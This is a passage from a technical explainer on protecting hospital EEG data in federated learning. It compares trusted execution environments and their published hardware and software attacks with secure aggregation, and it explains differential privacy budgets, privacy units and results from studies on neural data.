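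In Google's system, a separate key service, which itself runs in a TEE, issues the public keys. Each upload carries a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it and the settings they must use, and the key service gives the decryption key only to a program that matches the policy. A hospital using such a system would have to check only the key service, and it could send its update before the averaging program had started. The key service's software and the policies must also appear in a public log, so the operator can't secretly show one participant a different version.

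The key service erases the keys when they expire. This would help hospitals, because a server could otherwise keep encrypted updates until somebody broke into the TEE. However, Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't verify that the system keeps to the time limit.

### Rules the operator can't change

Updates leave the TEE only in the form the program releases, so the program can enforce rules the hospitals have agreed on. It could require a minimum number of sites, or add random noise to the sum for differential privacy. It could also reject an update that is far larger than the others, which a server that receives masked updates can't easily do.

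Requiring a minimum number of sites is weak protection by itself. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) points out that an operator could invent participants. If the program requires three hospitals and the operator supplies two fake ones that each hold 0, the sum equals hospital A's value, 5. Hospitals can prevent this by building a list of their own public keys into the program. A system for millions of phones has no such list, so Google's design relies on added noise to protect each person even if all the other participants are fake.

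The operator could also run the program twice, once with A's update and once without it, and subtract the second total, 7, from the first, 12, to recover A's update. Even if the program keeps a record of earlier runs, the operator could restore the machine to a state saved before the record existed. In Google's production system, the key service therefore stores the record together with the decryption keys, so wiping the record also destroys the keys. A hospital federation could use such a record to require the same hospitals in every round, so that the server couldn't compare rounds with different participants.

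### A TEE at the hospital

A hospital already holds its own recordings, so a TEE on its premises serves mainly to reassure the other members of the federation. They can check its attestation to verify that the agreed training code produced the update, including any noise the code was supposed to add. The attestation would still be valid if the hospital had trained on invented EEG, so they can't use it to verify that the recordings were real.

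A TEE can also hide the model from the hospital that trains it. The server would encrypt the shared model so that only the approved training program could open it. Staff at one hospital then couldn't run membership tests like those of Gupta and colleagues on each round's model, or subtract their own contribution from the average. With TEEs at both the server and the hospitals, nobody would see the updates or intermediate models before the federation released the final model. This would be a substantial gain in a federation of two or three hospitals, where masking offers little protection between members.

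A hospital that runs a TEE on its own server has physical control of the machine that is meant to keep it out. It can open the server at any time, so physical attacks are a greater concern than in a guarded data centre. *Differentially private cross-silo federated learning* (2020) proposes TEEs for well-resourced participants, but only as an additional layer of security.

Eichner and colleagues also mention training entirely inside TEEs at the server, which would allow models too large to send to participants. Hospitals would then upload encrypted recordings instead of updates, giving up the basic protection of federated learning, which is that recordings stay at the hospital. If the TEE failed, the attacker would have the EEG itself without needing to reconstruct it from updates.

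### Protected GPUs

Adding up updates doesn't require a graphics processor (GPU). In Rajabi and Toorani's smallest EEG federation, the updates from one round totaled about 1.9 megabytes, which an ordinary processor can add almost instantly. Training large models does require GPUs, and a TEE on the main processor doesn't automatically protect a GPU connected to it.

According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Nvidia's H100 GPU with a protected mode arrived in 2023, and Google announced cloud clusters with these GPUs in May 2025. In October 2025, Cheu and colleagues still listed support for such accelerators as a future improvement to Google's own system.

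Protecting training on a GPU requires buying or renting a suitable GPU and processor, and encrypting the data that pass between them. The encryption probably slows a small network proportionally more than a large one, because a small network does little computation on each batch. But many EEG networks are small enough to train without a GPU, so a hospital might be able to train one like Baykara and colleagues' seizure predictor inside a protected processor and avoid the expense.

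### Who has to be trusted instead

Eichner and colleagues argue that a TEE divides trust between the chip maker and everyone who runs the system. Participants' data stay private if either the hardware works as promised or the people running the system are honest. An attacker would have to find a flaw in the hardware and be in a position to exploit it. By this argument, a TEE at the server leaves hospitals no worse off than they would be without one. Cheu and colleagues add the condition that the chip maker and the operator don't collude.

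The division gives less protection when a hardware flaw is already public, because a dishonest operator then only has to exploit it. Eichner and colleagues did not design their first version to defend against processor flaws, side channels or physical attacks on the machine. In April 2024, they justified excluding physical attacks by saying that these demand "a very high degree of sophistication" and that no defence was known, but much cheaper attacks have appeared since.

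#### Attacks on the physical machine

The first of these attacks, BadRAM, appeared in December 2024 and needed only $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. Battering RAM followed in September 2025 and used a device costing less than 50 euros. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop both, says the weakness behind Battering RAM lies in the hardware architecture and is therefore hard to fix.

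Two other attacks in 2025, WireTap and TEE.fail, stole the keys that sign attestations. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* reports that anyone holding such a key can pass off any machine as genuine SGX hardware. TEE.fail worked on newer servers with DDR5 memory and used equipment costing under $1,000. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers in some cases obtained attestation keys from fully updated machines. They also used stolen keys to defeat Nvidia's GPU protection, so that AI programs could run without a TEE.

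De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) describe the most recent physical attack, *DDRop*. They put the cost of parts at $159 and have published the designs.

| Attack | Chips affected | Access needed | Result | Makers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, December 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP on 3rd and 4th generation EPYC | Physical access, or deep control of the server's software | Attacker can overwrite protected memory | AMD released firmware fixes |
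| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 memory | Physical access and control of the server's software | Attacker can reach protected data | Intel: out of scope. AMD: out of scope, no fix planned |
| WireTap, 2025 | Intel SGX on 3rd generation Xeon, DDR4 | Physical access, or tampering before delivery | Theft of an attestation key | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Theft of keys, including attestation keys | Intel: out of scope. AMD: out of scope, no fix planned |
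| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Brief physical access and control of the server's software | On TDX, attacker can read and change protected memory and forge attestations | The researchers informed both makers before publication |

Intel and AMD take much the same position on the physical attacks of 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the new research does not change the company's earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rule out fixes for the same reason. But in December 2025 AMD released updates for another physical attack that it also considered outside its threat model, as its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* records.

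Calling an attack "out of scope" means that the makers don't promise to protect against it, not that it is unlikely. De Meulemeester and colleagues list three groups who might get brief access to a server: insiders at the data centre, people who handle the equipment before delivery, and authorities that compel access. Hospitals can reduce the risk by choosing a well-guarded data centre, but a dishonest operator could still steal an attestation key from a machine elsewhere and use it to sign a report for an unprotected server. To rule that out, the hospitals would have to check which machine signed the report, as well as whether the signature was genuine.

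Attestation is more useful against flaws that hardware makers have fixed. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* explains that the attestation report shows whether a server has applied the BadRAM fix, so a hospital can refuse to send its model update to a server without the fix.

#### Attacks through software

Software-only attacks are a more serious concern for a federation that rents a cloud server, because the attacker doesn't need physical access to the machine. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. A malicious host who controlled the server's start-up firmware could read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation. The researchers confirmed the attack on AMD's Zen 5 server processors,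 and AMD released updates for Zen 3, 4 and 5.

*Mior* (2026) achieved the same result through a separate flaw. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts on a Zen 5 processor. It required control of the hypervisor, the start-up firmware and a plug-in device such as a graphics card. The researchers consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but did not test them. The article also reports that another attack, Skyfall, which required control of the hypervisor, recovered a disk-encryption key from a protected test machine.

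AMD treats the start-up firmware as untrusted in its threat model, so Mior is in scope. AMD lists security updates for Mior and Skyfall dated August 12, 2026, and planned to send server makers further firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. A hospital has to rely on the server's operator, the party the TEE is supposed to keep out, to install these updates.

Side channels are indirect signs of what a protected program is doing, such as its timing or its pattern of memory use. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) used them to reconstruct what people had typed into a language model running under Intel TDX. The attack required control of the host's software but no physical access, and it affected all three generations of Xeon processor they tested. Intel responds in its own *TDXRay* (2026) that developers can prevent such leaks by writing the protected software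 so that its memory use doesn't depend on secret data. AMD says in its *TDXRay* that the techniques are among the behaviours it already documents as out of scope.

The defence Intel recommends is well suited to adding up updates. A simple program can read every entry of every update in the same order, whatever the values are, so its pattern of memory use reveals little about them. Training on recordings inside a TEE is more complicated, and the developers would have to check every step. The defence also does not protect against Mior or Skyfall, which read protected data directly.

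If an attacker breaks a TEE at the server, they can see each hospital's individual updates, as they could in a federation without secure aggregation. The recordings remain at the hospitals, so the attacker would still have to reconstruct them from the updates, which is difficult after hundreds of local steps.

### Systems in use

Google has put its approach into production in the system of Cheu and colleagues, which gathers statistics on how people use generative AI tools. Phones upload encrypted data, a language model inside a TEE can summarise each upload separately, and the operator receives only combined results with noise added. This shows that key release and public logs work in a large service, but it does not test federated training because the system does not train a shared model.

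Meta's Papaya does train models. *Papaya* (2021) describes it as a production system that can update the shared model without waiting for every participant, and leaves differential privacy for future work. Eichner and colleagues summarise how it uses the TEE, which differs from the simple round described above. Each participant adds a random mask to its update, sends the result to the server, and sends the TEE only the short seed used to generate the mask. If A, B and C use masks of 7, 2 and 6, the server receives 12, 5 and 10, which total 27. The TEE regenerates the masks and releases only their total, 15, which the server subtracts to get 12, the sum of the original updates.

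The TEE in this design handles a short seed from each participant instead of a full update, and the masks don't have to cancel. If C drops out, the TEE releases 9, the total of the other two masks, and the server subtracts that from the masked total of 17 to get 8, the sum of the two remaining updates. Eichner and colleagues point out that Papaya doesn't let outsiders verify its privacy properties, while their own design is meant to allow this.

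Hospitals would have to adapt either system, since both serve large numbers of phones. It is unclear whether any federation of neural recordings uses a TEE. Sun and colleagues' list of the main lines of privacy research on neural data includes federated learning, differential privacy, cryptographic computation and secure aggregation, but not trusted hardware.

### Compared with secure aggregation

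Both methods can keep the server's operator from seeing single updates. They differ in how they fail and in what else they can enforce.

| | Secure aggregation with masks | TEE at the server |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious server | Hides single updates if enough hospitals are honest, but doesn't by itself check the model sent out | Fixes the program, including how it produces the model, unless the operator defeats the hardware |
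| Few sites | Hospitals can subtract their own shares, and enough of them can help the server remove another's masks | Hospitals can still subtract their own shares, but hold nothing that unlocks another's update |
| A hospital drops out | The others must help to remove leftover masks | The program adds up what has arrived, or waits, as agreed |
| Released model | No protection | No protection unless the program adds noise |

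Fixing the program can prevent the attack by Pasquini and colleagues, in which the server sends different models to different hospitals. If the approved program signs one model for each round and publishes its fingerprint, the operator can't prepare a special version for one hospital. But attestation wouldn't have stopped Badiya and colleagues' server, which openly specified an architecture that made reconstruction easier. The hospitals would have had to recognise the problem when they reviewed the code.

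*Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) says that a TEE also lets phones upload at different times, though they still have to be online to take part in training. This flexibility matters less for a few hospitals with reliable connections.

The masks used in secure aggregation rely on well-studied mathematical problems being hard to solve, and no published attack on them is comparable to the series of hardware flaws found since 2024. This favours masks for a small federation that needs only the sum of the hospitals' updates. The case for a trusted execution environment is stronger if the hospitals also want to check the server's program or enforce rules about who takes part.

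Hospitals could also combine secure aggregation with a TEE, which Eichner and colleagues consider an important direction for future work. Each hospital would mask its update before encrypting it for the TEE, so somebody who broke into the TEE would find only masked numbers. The extra computation would be small, since the basic masking protocol added about a tenth of a second per round to aggregation in Rajabi and Toorani's ten-site simulation. But the program in the TEE could no longer reject an oversized update, because it would not have access to any single update unmasked.

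## What differential privacy adds, and whom it protects

Secure aggregation and TEEs hide the computation but don't change its result, so hospitals B and C can still subtract their 3 and 4 from the sum of 12 to get A's 5. To limit what the result reveals, the hospitals have to change it, which they can do by adding a random number. If they add 2 and release 14, the same subtraction gives 7, and B and C can't tell how much of that is noise.

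Differential privacy is a mathematical bound on how much one unit of data can change what a procedure releases, and adding noise is the usual way to achieve it. The bound also covers anything later computed from the noisy result without going back to the recordings, so if the hospitals add noise throughout training, the bound covers the finished model too.

### What epsilon and delta permit

The definition compares two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that one of them lacks a particular unit of data. (Some versions replace the unit instead of removing it.) A randomised procedure $M$, such as training with noise, satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every such pair in either order and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

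$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

If $\delta$ is zero, adding or removing the unit changes the likelihood of any output by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$.

A survey with coin tosses shows how differential privacy works. Each person asked whether they have epilepsy secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. People with epilepsy then say yes 75% of the time, and people without it 25%. Because a person with epilepsy is three times as likely to say yes, $\varepsilon$ is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. A single yes is only weak evidence that someone has epilepsy, but the researcher can still estimate how common epilepsy is from the totals.

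With $\varepsilon = 1$ the factor is about 2.7, and with $\varepsilon = 8$ it is about 2,981. Suppose the employer in the epilepsy-clinic example initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the clinic trained its model on the applicant's data. If a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ covers all the applicant's data, access to the model can raise that estimate to at most 2.7%. With $\varepsilon = 8$ it could rise to 96.8%. Wang and colleagues' attack on heart recordings identified 26% of members at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, $\varepsilon = 1$ would limit any attack to identifying 2.7% of members, while $\varepsilon = 8$ would allow an attack to identify nearly all of them.

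These are worst-case limits, and real attacks usually achieve much less. *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025) cites guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, for treating an $\varepsilon$ of 1 or less as strong privacy.

The other parameter, $\delta$, is a small allowance for cases where the factor doesn't hold. It should be well below one divided by the number of patients, because a procedure that published each patient's recording with probability $\delta$ would satisfy the definition. With 1,000 patients and a $\delta$ of 0.001, that procedure would expose one patient on average.

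Even with a small $\varepsilon$, people can still learn things about a patient from the model. If the model shows that a certain EEG pattern precedes seizures, anyone who has a patient's EEG can look for the pattern, whether or not that patient took part in training.

### Clipping and noise

The noise has to be large enough to hide the biggest contribution that one unit could make. Gradients have no natural maximum size, so training has to impose one. The hospital chooses a length $C$ and shrinks any longer gradient to that length, which is called clipping. If $C$ is 5, the gradient $(6, 8)$, whose length is 10, becomes $(3, 4)$. The hospital then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma C$ to every entry, and divides by the number of gradients $L$:

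$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{L}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{L} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \|g_i\|/C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right).$$

This method is called DP-SGD. The noise is the same size whether there are 14 gradients or 14,000, so dividing by the group size $L$ leaves far more noise in a small group's average.

The noise is also a problem for large models, because every parameter receives it. Baykara and colleagues' seizure predictor has 330,242 parameters, so with $\sigma = 1$ the noise in one training step would have a total length of about 575 times $C$. If each of the 14 patients at the Siena site contributed one clipped gradient, the sum of the gradients could have a length of at most 14 times $C$. Some of the noise cancels over many steps, but each step also releases more information about the same patients, which increases the total $\varepsilon$.

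Adding up the $\varepsilon$ of every step gives a valid total, but it is usually higher than necessary. More careful accounting lowers it a lot, especially if each step uses a small random sample of the records, because an observer then can't tell which steps used a given record. Kato, Xiong and colleagues (2023) calculate in *ULDP-FL* that 100,000 steps with $\sigma = 5$, each on a random 1% of the records, give a total $\varepsilon$ of only 2.85 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$.

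### A window, a recording, a patient or a hospital

An $\varepsilon$ of 2.85 can mean strong protection for a patient or none at all, depending on the unit.

| Unit | What the noise is meant to hide |
|---|---|
| Window | Whether training used one particular segment of a few seconds |
| Recording | Whether training used one particular EEG session |
| Patient | Whether training used anything from this patient |
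| Hospital | Whether the hospital took part at all |

DP-SGD clips the gradient of each training example, which in EEG models is normally a window. Suppose a hospital trains this way with $\varepsilon = 1$ per window, and one patient contributes 500 windows. Removing one window can change the probability of an output by a factor of at most $e$, but removing all 500 can change it by a factor of up to $e^{500}$, a number with 218 digits. In Baykara and colleagues' best-performing federation, the CHB-MIT site trained on a similar number of windows per patient in each round, about 450 (10,000 windows from 22 patients).

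The standard bound for a group of $k$ records, which Kato and colleagues state, also includes $\delta$:

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + k\,e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\,\delta.$$

With 500 windows and a $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$, the last term alone is far greater than 1. Because no probability exceeds 1, the inequality would hold even if the hospital had added no noise. To get $\varepsilon = 1$ for the patient from this bound, the hospital would need $\varepsilon = 0.002$ per window, and the patient's $\delta$ would still be about 1.4%. Kato and colleagues show that, at a fixed $\delta$, their $\varepsilon$ of 2.85 for one record becomes 2,100 for 32 records and 11,400 for 64.

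The patient's actual exposure may be much smaller than the bound allows. The noise can hide a contribution of length $C$, and 500 windows can together contribute $500C$, but only if all their gradients point the same way. Otherwise the gradients partly cancel. However, heavily overlapping windows tend to have similar gradients, so a hospital can't count on much cancellation.

The hospital can avoid the problem by clipping per patient. It adds up the gradients from all of a patient's windows, clips the total to $C$ and then adds the noise. Each patient then counts as one contribution, whether they supplied five windows or 125,000. But the CHB-MIT site would have only 22 contributions to average instead of 10,000, so much more noise would remain. *Subject Data Auditing via Source Inference Attack in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2024) tested noise calibrated per record and per person against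 an attack on people whose records are spread across sites. The per-person noise defended better, but it brought the model's accuracy close to random guessing.

A guarantee for a whole hospital is stricter still, because it covers all the hospital's patients at once. In *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022) argue that it often protects the wrong party, since the patients are the ones who need protection and the law may require the hospital to disclose that it takes part. They propose that each hospital set its own $\varepsilon$ for the records it holds. They assume that each patient has only one record, and the proposal protects a patient only if that is true.

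### A patient recorded at two hospitals

Suppose hospitals A and B both have EEG from the same patient, and each trains with $\varepsilon = 1$ per patient. Each guarantee allows a factor of $e$, so for somebody who sees both updates the factors multiply to $e^2$, and the patient's $\varepsilon$ is 2. *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) points out that a guarantee for whole hospitals has the same gap, because it covers the removal of one hospital's data and a patient can have data at two.

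Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that nobody has records at two sites. *Cross-silo Federated Learning with Record-level Personalized Differential Privacy* (2024) makes the same assumption. This is doubtful for epilepsy, because a local hospital may refer a patient to a specialist centre that records them again.

Kato and colleagues instead limit each person's total contribution across all the sites. If A and B each clip the patient's contribution to $C/2$, the total can't exceed $C$, so the usual amount of noise is enough for both. The hospitals need to know which patients they share, and Kato and colleagues assume the hospitals have already matched their records.

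*Differentially Private EEG Feature Anonymization* (Sadiq and Toorani, 2026) describes one way to match patients across hospitals. The hospitals use a shared secret key to turn each patient's identifier into a pseudonym, so a patient gets the same pseudonym at every hospital. Differential privacy doesn't cover this step. The pseudonyms must stay out of any released data, because they would let people link a patient's records however noisy those records were.

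### Where to add the noise

Suppose hiding the largest possible contribution takes noise with a standard deviation of 1. A federation of $K$ sites can add that noise in three places.

- **At each site.** Every site adds noise of size 1 to its update before sending it. The noises are independent, so they partly cancel, and their sum has size $\sqrt{K}$.
- **In shares, under secure aggregation.** Every site adds noise of size $1/\sqrt{K}$ and then masks its update. The shares add up to noise of size 1. One share would be too little to protect an update by itself, but the masks hide the individual updates.
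- **Inside a TEE at the server.** The program adds up the updates and adds noise of size 1 once.

Dividing by $K$ gives the noise left in the average update.

| Number of sites | Full noise at each site | Shares, or a TEE |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

With eight hospitals, adding full noise at each site leaves 2.8 times as much noise in the average as the other two methods do. The ratio grows with the number of participants, but large federations can tolerate it because little noise remains in their average. Three hospitals using the least noisy method still have about ten times as much noise in their average as 1,000 phones using the noisiest one.

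Small federations also gain little privacy from random sampling of sites. Liu and colleagues note that hospitals usually all take part in every round, so an observer knows who contributed. Gül, Gülümser and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Federated Class-Incremental Learning for EEG Mental State Classification*, calculated the effect of sampling for five clients. Including each client in a round with a probability of one in five, instead of always, lowered $\varepsilon$ by only about 9%.

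Adding noise in shares has another weakness when there are few hospitals, because each hospital knows its own share and can subtract it from the sum. In a federation of three, that removes a third of the noise variance, and two colluding hospitals can remove two thirds. The hospitals can compensate by adding larger shares, although this reduces accuracy somewhat. With a TEE, no hospital knows the noise, but an attacker who breaks the hardware sees the updates before noise is added.

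Liu and colleagues point out that a hospital that adds the full noise itself protects its updates from both the server and the other hospitals. On road-sensor measurements used to classify vehicles, they found that sites did better with their own models than with the shared one when there was no noise. With noise, the shared model could do better, because averaging cancelled part of the noise. Further training at each site then helped less than usual, because it added fresh noise that wasn't averaged across sites.

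### What noise has cost on neural data

Sadiq and Toorani tested the effect of noise on 122 clinical EEG recordings from 17 patients, five of whom were labeled as having epilepsy. They computed 363 features from each window of a recording, such as the power in each frequency band, and averaged them into one vector per patient, so the unit of privacy was the patient. They clipped each vector to a maximum norm of 2 and added noise to it, with $\varepsilon$ between 0.5 and 20 and a $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$.

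Without noise, a small neural network classified 12 of the 17 patients correctly (70.6%). With Gaussian noise at $\varepsilon = 10$, it labelled everyone as having epilepsy, which was correct for five patients (29.4%). Accuracy fell because the noise was much larger than the features. A vector of 363 features with a Euclidean norm of 2 has a typical entry of about 0.1, while the noise added to each entry had a standard deviation of 2.0. Even at $\varepsilon = 20$, the noisy features had a correlation of only 0.07 with the originals.

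This test is harsher than federated training would be, because it releases a separate noisy list for every patient, so the noise is never averaged out. The baseline is also weak, since its 70.6% accuracy is no better than calling every patient healthy, although the network correctly identified three of the five epilepsy patients. Sadiq and Toorani drew the noise only once for each setting and ran no attack.

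The paper acknowledges two gaps in its guarantee. It rescaled the features using medians and spreads computed from the same patients, which the guarantee doesn't cover. It also tested another kind of noise, Laplace, at about a nineteenth of the size a formal guarantee would need, and accuracy still fell to 23.5%.

*A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* (Ubaida, Haider and colleagues, 2026) used functional MRI from 871 people at 17 sites, 403 of them diagnosed with autism. In one experiment, the sites sent out each person's predicted probability of autism, and a combiner merged the predictions of two models using two weights. Adding noise while training those two weights, at an $\varepsilon$ of about 6.4, left the AUC unchanged at 0.703, but the sites still sent out the probabilities without noise. Adding noise to the probabilities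 as well lowered the AUC from 0.690 to 0.519, close to guessing.

The first result shows that protection depends on where the noise is added, since a low $\varepsilon$ for two weights doesn't protect the probabilities that the sites send. Tai similarly found that adding noise while training a classifier left attributes decodable from EEG embeddings.

Ubaida and colleagues also tested membership inference on a network trained on half of the participants. Without noise, two attacks that used only the predicted probabilities scored 0.715 and 0.710, higher than the network's AUC of 0.610 for detecting autism. Adding noise to the probabilities lowered the attacks' scores to 0.539 and 0.526. In Gupta and colleagues' study, adding noise during training had likewise weakened both the attacks and the model.

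In a federated version with 30 rounds, each site clipped its whole update and added noise. The AUC fell from 0.630 to 0.500, exactly chance, even though an $\varepsilon$ of about 58 guarantees almost no privacy. The benchmark doesn't state what unit this $\varepsilon$ protects. Clipping whole updates suggests a site, but the accounting assumes per-example clipping. Ubaida and colleagues call their budgets "illustrative rather than certified". Their accounting also leaves out the noise on the probabilities, so that result has no valid $\varepsilon$.

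Gül and colleagues trained a model to recognise five mental states, such as relaxed or drowsy, from a headband with four electrodes. Their privacy guarantee applies to each client as a whole. Four clients were individual people, and the fifth was a pool of 29 recording sessions. Adding noise to the whole model gave an $\varepsilon$ of about 100,000. They reduced this to about 500 by adding noise only to the last layer, which has 325 of the model's 23,909 parameters, and then to 10.4 by training for three rounds instead of nine.

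At that setting, accuracy was 23.9% both with and without noise. Guessing would score 20%, so the model had little accuracy to lose, and the result is weak evidence that the noise was harmless. The other 23,584 parameters went out without noise, so the $\varepsilon$ of 10.4 doesn't cover the update as a whole. Gül and colleagues say this and warn that reconstruction and membership inference remain possible through the unprotected part. They assume secure aggregation and ran no attack.

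| Study and release | $\varepsilon$ | Unit | Without noise | With noise | Attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadiq and Toorani, EEG features | 10 | Patient | 70.6% correct | 29.4% correct | None |
| Ubaida and colleagues, predicted probabilities | No valid figure | Not stated | AUC 0.690 | AUC 0.519 | Membership, reduced from about 0.71 to 0.53 |
| Ubaida and colleagues, federated updates | About 58, not certified | Not stated | AUC 0.630 | AUC 0.500 | None |
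| Gül and colleagues, federated updates | 10.4, last layer only | Client | 23.9% correct | 23.9% correct | None |

Sadiq and Toorani describe another federated EEG system, a 2025 design by Luo and colleagues that recognises epilepsy and adds Gaussian noise to each site's parameters before the server combines them. Sun and colleagues list a similar study on sleep staging. But no result in the table combines a valid privacy guarantee for each patient with a useful model and a test against an attack.

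Noise may also reduce accuracy more for some people than for others. *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* reports that a model for detecting high blood pressure lost more accuracy on healthy people than on patients as $\varepsilon$ fell. An EEG model that lost accuracy in the same way would raise more false alarms.

### Noise against reconstruction

Two studies from 2025 tested on images whether adding noise stops reconstruction. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy*, attacked gradients from a small network trained on handwritten digits. They chose a starting point from which the attack worked reliably. The attack recovered recognisable digits when training added no noise, but produced only meaningless noise when training used DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 8$.

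Setting $\varepsilon = 8$ can stop reconstruction while still permitting near-certain membership inference. The released gradient can multiply the odds in favour of the right image by about 3,000, which is enough to pick one image from a short list of candidates but not to work out 1,024 unknown pixels from scratch. The same reasoning suggests that noise that prevents EEG reconstruction might not prevent identity linkage. If an attacker has reference recordings of 102 people and knows that one of them took part, a factor of 3,000 could raise the chance of naming the right person from about 1% to about 97%.

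Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues measured how much the noise reduced accuracy on a different task, distinguishing photographs of hot dogs from photographs of other food. At $\varepsilon = 8$, accuracy fell from 58.4% to 56.2% for a small network trained from scratch, and from 97.2% to 96.4% for a large pre-trained network when they trained only its last layer. Hospitals might therefore lose less accuracy if they start from a model trained on public EEG, though nobody in these studies tested that.

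Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues also tested a variant in which the disturbance is proportional to each parameter. It slightly improved accuracy, but the attack worked as well as it did without any protection. They found this surprising because the variant is supposed to be differentially private. But the formula, as they write it, adds a fixed penalty to the training objective and no random noise. A gradient that depends on the data can't be differentially private without randomness, so the failure isn't evidence against differential privacy.

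In *Sensitivity-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Medical Imaging*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested the attack by Hatamizadeh and colleagues on chest X-rays and retinal photographs, with ten simulated clients. Without noise, most reconstructed X-rays had an SSIM of 0.5 to 0.6. Three methods of adding noise at $\varepsilon = 1$ reduced the average SSIM to between 0.06 and 0.09. The average X-ray image used by Hatamizadeh and colleagues scored 0.37 before any attack, so an attacker facing this much noise might do better to guess that image. Raising $\varepsilon$ made both the models and the reconstructions more accurate.

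Their own method adds more noise to the images that are easiest to reconstruct. Each client identifies these by first attacking its own images. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the model was right 59% of the time, compared with 42% and 45% for the two other methods. But the amount of noise depends on the private images, while the proof treats each image's share of $\varepsilon$ as fixed beforehand. The formal guarantee is therefore less certain than the measured protection.

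Zheng and colleagues used batches of one image, which favours the attacker, so the noise passed a demanding test in that respect. But both studies set $\varepsilon$ per image, and neither tested data from a patient with hundreds of similar examples, as an EEG patient would have.
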